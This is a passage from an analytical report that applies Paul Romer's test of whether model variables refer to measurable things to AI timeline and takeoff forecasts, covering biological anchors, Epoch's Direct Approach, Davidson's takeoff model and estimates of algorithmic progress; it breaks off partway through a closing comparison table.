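# What the variables in AI timeline and takeoff models measure

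## Romer's test and the models it is applied to

AI timeline models are mathematical forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. Takeoff models forecast how fast AI will progress after that, when AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Both borrow from economists' models of growth, in which labour and equipment produce new ideas that make later labour and equipment more productive. The forecasts depend on quantities such as the efficiency of training methods or the quality of a researcher's judgement, some of which are far easier to observe than others.

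A variable in such a model is a named symbol. The forecast is about the world only if the name refers to something real (the variable's referent) and someone can find out how much of it there is.

### Two links

The economist Paul Romer set out this requirement for his own field in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He asked for a tight connection between words and symbols, so that a term in the text means what the variable of that name means in the equations, and another between theory and measurement, so that the variable corresponds to something a person can observe. He coined the word "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols as a mathematical theory does but "leaves ample room for slippage" in both connections.

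Romer's example of a term that passes is "capital" in Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. Economists usually write the model as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, A the state of technology, K capital, L labour and α a number between 0 and 1. National statisticians publish a series for K, and anyone can look at the kinds of machines and buildings it covers. Romer argued that because "capital" had a precise meaning in the equations, economists could link the theory's claims just as precisely to claims about data.

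Romer's example of a failure is "location", an input in a 2010 model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who were studying know-how that a company can use in many places at once. Their earlier paper on the same framework, *Openness, Technology Capital, and Development* (2007), treated a country as a quantity of locations, at each of which a firm can run one operation per unit of know-how, so the term has a role in the equations. Romer objected that location has no unit, that nobody could observe one, and that economic geographers had already given the word a different exact meaning. McGrattan and Prescott made the number of locations proportional to population, which gives a figure but no way to check it. Romer asked whether an additional 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an additional five-year-old, which cannot be determined from the equations.

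An unmeasured variable does not by itself make a model an example of mathiness. In a follow-up post, *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, Romer denied that unrealistic assumptions, abstract models of no use with data, or plain errors count as mathiness. He was objecting to a style that lets a writer draw conclusions the model does not support. The economist Andolfatto (2015) read this as a softening of the original charge and doubted that the word had any agreed definition. That is a fair complaint about the word, but the two questions behind it are clearer, and one can ask them about a model without accusing its makers of anything.

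### The dispute over capital

Romer's example, capital, is contested. In 1953 the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson asked in what units economists measure capital, and the argument that followed lasted two decades. A lathe, a lorry and a warehouse have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up their values. But a machine's value depends on the interest rate, whether it is calculated from future earnings or past costs, because those earnings and costs occur at different dates. The theory Robinson attacked held that the quantity of capital determines the interest rate, which makes the reasoning circular. *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital* (Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura, 2024) traces this circularity and recounts how Paul Samuelson, who led the other side, conceded in 1966 that, contrary to the older theory, a fall in the interest rate need not lead firms to use more capital-intensive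 methods.

Solow himself had worked out that a single index of capital is legitimate only if the rate at which one capital good can replace another does not depend on how much labour is in use. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow’s “Three Denials”*, repeat his examples of brick and wooden buildings, which may meet the condition, and one-ton and two-ton trucks, which probably do not. Solow wrote that the condition "will not often be even approximately satisfied in the real world". Franklin Fisher later derived conditions for the whole production function, which real economies do not meet either, and found that combining different kinds of labour or output into a single index raises the same problem as it does for capital.

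Solow defended the aggregate production function on practical grounds, calling it an "illuminating parable" or else a device for handling data, to be dropped once it stops giving good results. Felipe and McCombie reply that good results prove little. Statisticians record output in money, which by accounting definition equals wages plus profits, so a fitted function tends to reproduce the shares of wages and profits whatever the technology is. Fisher's 1971 simulations support this. In artificial economies where no aggregate production function existed, the function still fitted well as long as labour's share stayed roughly constant.

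Most of these critics side with Robinson, but the central points rest on what Samuelson and Solow conceded. INET's *What Even Famous Mainstream Economists Miss About the Cambridge Capital Controversies* uses the controversies directly against Romer's paper. Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt* also says Robinson won, and adds that most economists still aggregate capital because they find it useful.

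Solow's capital therefore passes Romer's test less cleanly than Romer wrote. The test itself still holds, since Robinson's question about units, asked some sixty years before him, also concerned the link between theory and measurement. The episode even makes the test stricter. A published series has to measure the thing the theory is about, and the series for capital is a sum of money standing in for a collection of machines. Nor does a close fit to the data show that a variable refers to something real, if the fit would have been close anyway.

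### From growth economics to AI forecasts

Romer wrote about growth economics, and this report extends his test to AI forecasts, which he did not do. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter essay, has already used his term "mathiness" to criticize *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superhuman AI that a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025 along with supporting models. The essay credits the term to cognitive scientists and does not mention Romer. Unlike the sections below, it does not go through the variables one at a time.

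For that purpose, it helps to sort variables by how anyone could learn their values. The four grades below are a working classification, not taken from Romer or the forecasters.

- Measured: someone has published values from a procedure that others can repeat. The air temperature at a weather station is an everyday case.
- Measured by proxy: someone measures a related quantity, and an assumed link carries it to the variable. Climatologists estimate the temperatures of past centuries from the width of tree rings, on the assumption that warm summers made wide rings.
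- Counterfactually defined: the meaning comes from an experiment that one could describe but that nobody has run. An example is the extra time that commuters would spend on the road if the city closed a certain bridge for a month.
- Defined only inside the model: the value is whatever makes the equations fit, and no procedure exists for observing it. Think of a "team spirit" number in a football-prediction program, which the programmer adjusts until the program reproduces last season's results.

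Capital in the national accounts is measured by proxy. A variable's grade can change, as it would in the bridge example if the city closed the bridge and timed the traffic. A forecast can be right even if it relies on a variable with a low grade, but a reader who doubts the variable's value has no observation to check it against.

### The common skeleton

Recent timeline and takeoff models share much of their structure. The fullest version is the AI Futures Model of December 2025, which its makers describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025); a reader's summary in the discussion under that post puts the main equations in one place. They begin with a measure of how much AI progress has accumulated:

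E = C × S

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. S is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given performance. Researchers estimate S mostly by comparing older and newer training methods. E is effective compute, the product of C and S. If a developer uses ten times the compute of the reference year, and its methods need a quarter as much compute for the same result, E is 40 times the reference level.

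S grows because people, and increasingly AI systems, do research. The model's makers build research effort R from three ingredients:

R = T × X, with X = (α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

T is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. X is the rate at which the project gets experiments done. It depends on K, the compute available for experiments (in Solow's model, K is capital), and on L, coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. By default, doubling the number of coders working in parallel raises L by only about 40%. The weight α sets the relative importance of K and L, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The model's median value for ρ is −0.155. When ρ is negative, experiment compute puts a ceiling on X, however much coding labour is added.

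The formula for X is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, which Solow and three co-authors introduced in 1961. The Cobb-Douglas form, in which Solow's growth model is usually written, is the special case where ρ approaches zero. The forecasters are therefore using economists' aggregate production function, which raises the question of whether a single number can represent many unlike kinds of labour or equipment.

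The next equation turns effort into progress. It is known as the Jones law, after the growth economist Charles Jones:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises. The exponent b expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and forecasters infer it from past rates of research input and progress. If effort stays constant, each doubling of S takes 2^b times as long as the one before, which means the same time if b is 0 and twice as long if b is 1. To keep S growing at a steady rate, effort has to grow b times as fast as S.

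The variables form a feedback loop. As E rises, AI systems take over a larger share of coding tasks and their research taste improves, which raises R, then S, and then E again. In the extreme case, AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and only taste improves. If each doubling of E brings m doublings of taste, R is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−b). Progress speeds up when m is larger than b and slows down when it is smaller, so a small difference between the two exponents can determine whether the forecast is for explosive progress.

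To convert E into a date, modellers need a threshold, a level of effective compute at which they assume AI reaches a milestone. The AI Futures Model includes a threshold for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Earlier modellers derived their thresholds from estimates of computation in the human brain, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

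Since nobody knows the right values for all these parameters, most of the modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, runs the model forward, records the year in which E crosses the threshold, and repeats this many times. If 30% of the runs cross before 2030, the modellers report a 30% probability. The results reflect the uncertainty in the inputs, but the method treats a distribution fitted to data and a guessed one in the same way. The AI Futures Model describes only some of its parameter values as supported by data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

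The modellers also adjust the model's output. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030.

### The main models

- Biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) has effective compute and a threshold based on the human brain, but no loop from AI back to research. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.
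- The Full Takeoff Model (Tom Davidson, 2023) adds the loop, by dividing research into tasks that AI takes over step by step. With Davidson's settings it gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything.
- GATE (Epoch AI, a research institute, 2025) uses a similar method and gives 2034 with its median parameters.
- The *AI 2027* timelines and takeoff models (Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, April 2025) forecast a "superhuman coder" and the steps from there to superintelligence.
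- *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) covers only the period after AI has taken over AI research, with no growth in compute.
- The AI Futures Model (the AI Futures Project, December 2025) replaced the *AI 2027* models and joins timelines and takeoff in one system.

The AI Futures Project's latest model puts the median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than its previous model did. The project's forecasters attribute most of the shift to changes in how they modelled the automation of research, and say these changes affected their views more than new evidence from the eight months between the models did.

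## The compute required for transformative AI

A model's training requirement is the level of effective compute it uses as its threshold. Several later models build on the estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020).

She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to adapt them. She meant a single AI model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her answer is in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The numbers are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

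### From the brain to a number

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one known case of general intelligence, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She called the several possible answers biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read.

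The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed 10^16 seconds of evolution and 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a small worm performing 10^4 operations per second. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP.

The three neural network anchors start from the brain's speed. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, which training sets. Cotra calculated the cost of training as

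training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of such stretches of experience that training takes, and it grows with the number of parameters P, roughly as P^0.8. Cotra put F at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and P at about 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain. With a horizon of nine hours, or about 3×10^4 seconds, her median requirement implies an N of about 10^14:

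10^16 × 3×10^4 × 10^14 = 3×10^34 FLOP

The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets P much lower, at the 7.5×10^8 bytes of information in human DNA, and uses a horizon of one to 32 years.

Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight, her probability that it describes the real requirement.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
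| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^28 instead of 10^27 because Cotra had already removed some low values from it.

### Counts and judgements

Some of these inputs are measurements. Geneticists know the size of the genome, a figure Cotra considered fairly certain. Biologists have estimated the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) and how often each one fires (0.1 to 2 times per second). Engineers can count the operations that existing networks perform per parameter, and training runs show how much more data networks need as they grow.

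The figure for the brain's speed is less certain. Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rates gives between 10^13 and 2×10^15 firings per second, but researchers must then decide how many arithmetic operations each firing is worth. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the retina and estimated 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain, a hundredth of Cotra's central figure.

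Other inputs are judgements, and Cotra labelled them as such. She chose the factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrarily". She thought engineers could probably improve on evolution, but left the evolution anchor at 10^41, partly to allow roughly for computation she had not counted, such as computation by the precursors of neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

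Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon H, which she thought could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. One of her illustrations shows how much the effective horizon depends on how the training data is divided among skills. It assumes that a fraction q of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody has measured q for a transformative model because no such model exists.

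The weights are also judgements, and they can stop measuring the probability of a hypothesis about brains. Marius Hobbhahn reworked the forecast with his own numbers in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He told readers to mostly ignore his anchor weights because he had adjusted them to move the final date, allowing for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out.

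### An economic effect and a training run

"Transformative" describes AI's effect on the world, but the symbol in Cotra's model stands for the size of a training run. The model estimates when some project can afford a run of that size. The word and the symbol, which form Romer's first link, therefore match only loosely. A company could train such a system and not deploy it, or laws and slow adoption could limit its effects. Several smaller systems could also transform the economy together, even if none of them required a training run that large.

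The definition of transformative AI affects the arithmetic at one point, the horizon length H. Cotra thought that networks trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human work, including customer service calls and routine coding. If the economic effect also depends on AI that learns new skills over months, the horizon has to be longer. Cotra linked the amount of economic growth to a value of H by judgement when she set the weights, rather than with an equation.

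As a result, the same estimate can be presented as a forecast of different things. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Cotra wrote the report, presents her forecast in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) as evidence about AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. The AI Futures Project describes it as a forecast of AGI. These kinds of AI may all arrive at about the same time, but the FLOP estimate is not evidence that they will.

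### What a failed run rules out

Existing models provide some evidence about the requirement. If a developer trains a very large model and the world changes little, the requirement is probably higher than the compute used to train that model. Forecasters account for this by cutting off the low end of their distribution and renormalizing, or scaling up the rest so that it sums to 100% again.

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI requires between 10^23 and 10^33 FLOP and gives each of the ten orders of magnitude a probability of 10%. The median is 10^28 FLOP. A developer then completes a 10^25 FLOP training run that doesn't produce transformative AI. The forecaster rules out the two lowest orders of magnitude, which held 20% of the probability, and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8. Each is now 12.5%, and the median is 10^29 FLOP. The failure raises the median requirement,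 but it also raises the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will be enough, from 10% to 12.5%. It gives no information about the relative probabilities of the remaining values.

Cotra applied a softer version of this correction. She started from AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft. Its training run used about 10^23 FLOP, the most of any in 2019. She assigned zero probability to compute requirements below that level, left those above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and phased the correction out in between. She argued that if a transformative model had been within reach, companies would have paid much more than the roughly $1 million it cost to train AlphaStar. The correction removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one, and barely changed the others.

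Evidence from training runs is one-sided. A failed run shows only that one method with one set of data was not enough, and the economic effects of a successful run might take years to appear. A success would show that its compute was enough, but not that less would have failed. It would also use the algorithms of its own year, so a forecaster would have to convert the result into 2020 terms. Settling Cotra's number would require training ever larger models with 2020 methods until one proved transformative. Nobody is likely to do this, so the requirement is defined by a counterfactual, with a lower limit that rises as developers scale up.

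### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that did without the brain. Its Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed, starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to actual training runs. The formula predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human writing:

loss = floor + 306/P^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

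P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable.

The excess over the floor determines how fast an ideal statistical judge could tell the model's text from a human's. If the excess halves, the judge needs twice as much text. Epoch counted an AI as transformative if a human judge could not reliably tell its text from an expert's within a certain length, which Epoch based on a typical scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens. Epoch reasoned that AI able to produce such papers could do science, and that cheap automated science would transform the economy.

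The slowdown factor measures how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a model from a person. Epoch had no reliable data on it, so it polled its own staff. The poll produced a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch called this perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. At a factor of 53, a model can pass for human over 5,600 tokens if it could go undetected by an ideal judge for about 105.

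The compute estimate depends heavily on that poll. The formula's exponents imply that halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute, if the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data. Moving the slowdown factor from the 85th percentile to the 15th therefore multiplies the requirement by several billion. The scaling law is measured, but the estimate loses that precision when the law is extended to human judges.

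Epoch then made two adjustments. First, it treated the result as an upper limit, because developers may find ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved each requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. Second, it accounted for the fact that the largest training runs at the time had reached about 10^25 FLOP without producing transformative AI. It treated the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event that becomes more likely each year as runs grow, and considered how many years developers had already spent at each scale, rather than applying a sharp cutoff.

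The default settings gave a median date of 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch presented this as what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' overall view.

The slowdown factor at least has a clear meaning, and researchers could measure it by giving trained judges real and generated papers and counting how much text the judges need to tell them apart. This measurement would replace the poll, but it would not show that an AI whose papers pass for human ones can do the research that such papers report.

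### Davidson's gap and GATE

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson took the Full Takeoff Model's compute requirement for AGI from the biological anchors method. He added a lower threshold for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The effective FLOP gap is his term for how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train this less capable AI. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he found anything from one to eight plausible.

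A larger gap means a longer takeoff. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to cross. In Davidson's model, growth also speeds up during the takeoff as AI takes over more of the research.

Davidson began at 20% because a single success such as automated driving could reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be having a nearly transformative effect. These are sensible reasons for a definition, but they do not establish the size of the gap, for which he had only weak evidence from machine learning and biology. Economists could try to observe the lower threshold by listing tasks and testing AI on them. The upper threshold is the AGI requirement, which has all the difficulties of the biological anchors, so nobody can measure the gap before AI has crossed it.

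GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and the economy, sets its compute requirement by the same method. It adds investors, who pay for compute out of the output that automation produces, so how quickly the economy approaches full automation depends partly on the returns from earlier automation. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are conditional on its assumptions. It recommends using the model to study the general pattern of automation and calls the numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

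### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected using brains to estimate the compute required for transformative AI. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary debate with earlier forecasters, beginning with Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI.

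Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on the supply of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build minds, and a function that converts a level of knowledge into the computing power required. Forecasters can plot the supply of computing power, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to quantify, and he wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the function. Knowing the supply precisely therefore doesn't help to predict the date. He compared this to a joke law by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate when the world would be destroyed without knowing today's minimum.

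He also thought the brain was a poor guide to the function. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can often do in sequence with less computation. He expected that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the estimate serves as a rough upper limit. Training one giant network is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and if it would work with a given amount of compute, anyone who finds a better method will get there sooner. Cotra's own figures fit this reading, since she put the chance that her long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work at about 80%. This reply answers the objection that brains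 and computers differ in efficiency, but it still relies on her judgement that brute force would work at that scale. A model that outputs a median date also uses the estimate as more than a limit.

A second reply is that the record so far favors brain-based forecasts. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, notes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has displaced deep learning, and that progress can still be measured as growth in effective compute. The AI Futures Project adds that brain-based forecasts have held up surprisingly well, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Both points count against the view that such forecasts are worthless. But both sources accept that AGI has not arrived, so the record so far supports the assumption of steady progress but cannot confirm the compute requirement. Alexander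 also remarks that the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, but he is relying on an impression of that distance.

### The revised dates

Cotra later judged her forecast too slow. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that in 2020 the model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She had since moved her median to 2040.

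Alexander attributes the error mainly to the speed of algorithmic progress, which forecasters convert into an equivalent amount of extra compute. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Citing John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year, while the figure from Epoch's data was 10.7. Growing from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to a requirement of 10^35 would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

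He concludes that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out and the medium-horizon hypothesis alone gives nearly the same dates. This holds for the average, but the individual anchors differ more. If the long-horizon median of 10^38 is right, transformative AI arrives about three years later even at the faster rate, and the evolution anchor delays it by about six.

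The Full Takeoff Model is similarly sensitive to growth rates. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating the Full Takeoff Model's inputs for the faster growth of compute and algorithms moves its median for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Crox's recalculation gives 2030. These updates change the estimate of how fast developers approach the compute requirement, but add no evidence about its size. The AI Futures forecasters dropped the comparison with the brain from their model because they judged that, by 2025, the trend in the length of coding tasks was better evidence about the requirement.

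## Effective compute and software efficiency

The growth rate of effective compute affected the dates of the brain-based forecasts more than the choice of anchor did. That rate combines the growth of training compute C, which developers can count, with the growth of software efficiency S, which researchers have to infer.

### Counting training compute

Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6×10^24 FLOP. The EU AI Act uses this count as a regulatory threshold and places extra requirements on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

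The main obstacle to measuring C is disclosure, because C is measured only for models whose developers publish the details and is otherwise estimated. Epoch AI keeps a widely used database of AI models, but it can estimate training compute for only some of them, and outsiders have no good figure for many recent closed models. Most estimates cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but omit post-training, in which developers refine the model with human feedback and reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They also usually omit any compute that a larger model used to produce training data.

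### Software efficiency as a residual

Economists do not observe A, the state of technology in Solow's growth model, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not explain, known as the Solow residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way. They work out how much capability would have risen from extra training compute alone and attribute the rest of the increase to better algorithms.

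A residual contains every error in the other terms. If a developer used twice as much compute as the database records, the estimate of S comes out twice as high as it should. AI researchers do have an advantage over economists, because they can train a new model with old methods, while nobody can rerun the economy of 1955. This allows a direct measurement of S:

1. Choose a performance level, such as a certain prediction loss on a fixed set of texts.
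2. Choose a reference algorithm and the newer algorithm to compare with it.
3. Train models of several sizes with each, and find the least compute at which each algorithm reaches the chosen level.
4. Divide the compute that the reference algorithm needed by the compute that the newer one needed.

Choosing a performance level also sets the scale, since a lower loss takes more compute with either algorithm. If the ratio were the same at every scale, S would be a single number regardless of the level chosen.

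### Two algorithms at three scales

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the ratio is constant. They compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, the design that replaced it. They trained small models of both kinds and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

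Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

Both curves have a floor of 1.9. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows.

Suppose a developer trains a Transformer with 10^16 FLOP. The second formula gives a loss of about 4.7. According to the first formula, an LSTM needs about 1.5×10^17 FLOP to reach the same loss. With the LSTM as the reference, effective compute E is therefore 1.5×10^17 and S is 15. The same calculation at larger budgets gives very different ratios:

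| Transformer's compute (C) | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss (E) | S = E/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.7 | 1.5×10^17 | 15 |
| 10^19 | 3.4 | 2×10^21 | 220 |
| 10^22 | 2.7 | 3×10^25 | 3,200 |

The published coefficients are rounded, so the ratios are approximate. The Transformer's efficiency advantage can only be stated for a specified scale, because each tenfold increase in C multiplies S by about 2.4 even though neither algorithm changes. The ratio also depends on which algorithm gets the stated budget. If the Transformer gets 10^22 FLOP, the ratio is about 3,200. If the LSTM gets 10^22 FLOP, a Transformer reaches the same loss with about 3×10^19, a ratio of about 340.

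The rows for larger amounts of compute are extrapolations, because Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than about 29 million parameters. Nobody is likely to train an LSTM with 3×10^25 FLOP to check the last row.

### Where the measured progress came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. It fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell roughly threefold each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Many forecasters adopted the yearly figure.

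Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total efficiency gain by measuring individual improvements. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a small Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

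Scale explained the rest. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a later change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data, contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes included contribute 2.6. Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year, and the first two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

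On this account, developers made most of the measured progress by applying more compute to two ideas. Historical data alone can hardly show this, because training budgets grew about fourfold per year while the algorithms improved, and a statistical fit cannot easily separate the two trends. The 2024 study considered changes in the scaling exponents but left them out of its main model because its fits suggested they had little effect. The experiments can better test the claim because they vary the algorithm and the compute independently. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, supports them with a literature review, which found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

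The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With the curve held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the 3,360-fold total falls to 485 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. Gundlach and colleagues also could not rule out that the LSTMs would scale better with more careful tuning, and they did not test better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the method in an earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

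Scale dependence matters most for takeoff models in which AI improves its own software while compute stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme illustration. In the symbols used here, it replaces E = C × S with

E = C × min(S, C)

where min(S, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. Once S exceeds C, a further improvement in algorithms adds nothing until the developer has more compute. The paper also offers a reason why the real limit may be weaker. Researchers may have found algorithms that pay off at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they could look for other kinds of improvement.

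*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute also slows that progress. This assumption excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so the model is not evidence against one.

### From three times a year to sixty

Two estimates from December 2025 put the yearly gain well above threefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of many tests into one capability score per model. They then fitted

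capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contained four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 per year. Software efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

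The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4-fold per year and Llama 3.1 alone about 20-fold, because with a low k, compute accounts for less of the improvement and software for more. The full range is 1 to 50. The formula also uses the same k for old and new methods, which assumes there is none of the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the data to test it.

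The higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he took the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line to the falling compute. The median decline was 16-fold per year. An average with weights Scher chose himself gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

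The individual lines range from 2-fold per year at one score level to about 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He also suggested that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determined the result. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew this second criticism. Shah still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up.

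| Source | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs from 2012 to 2023, in experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
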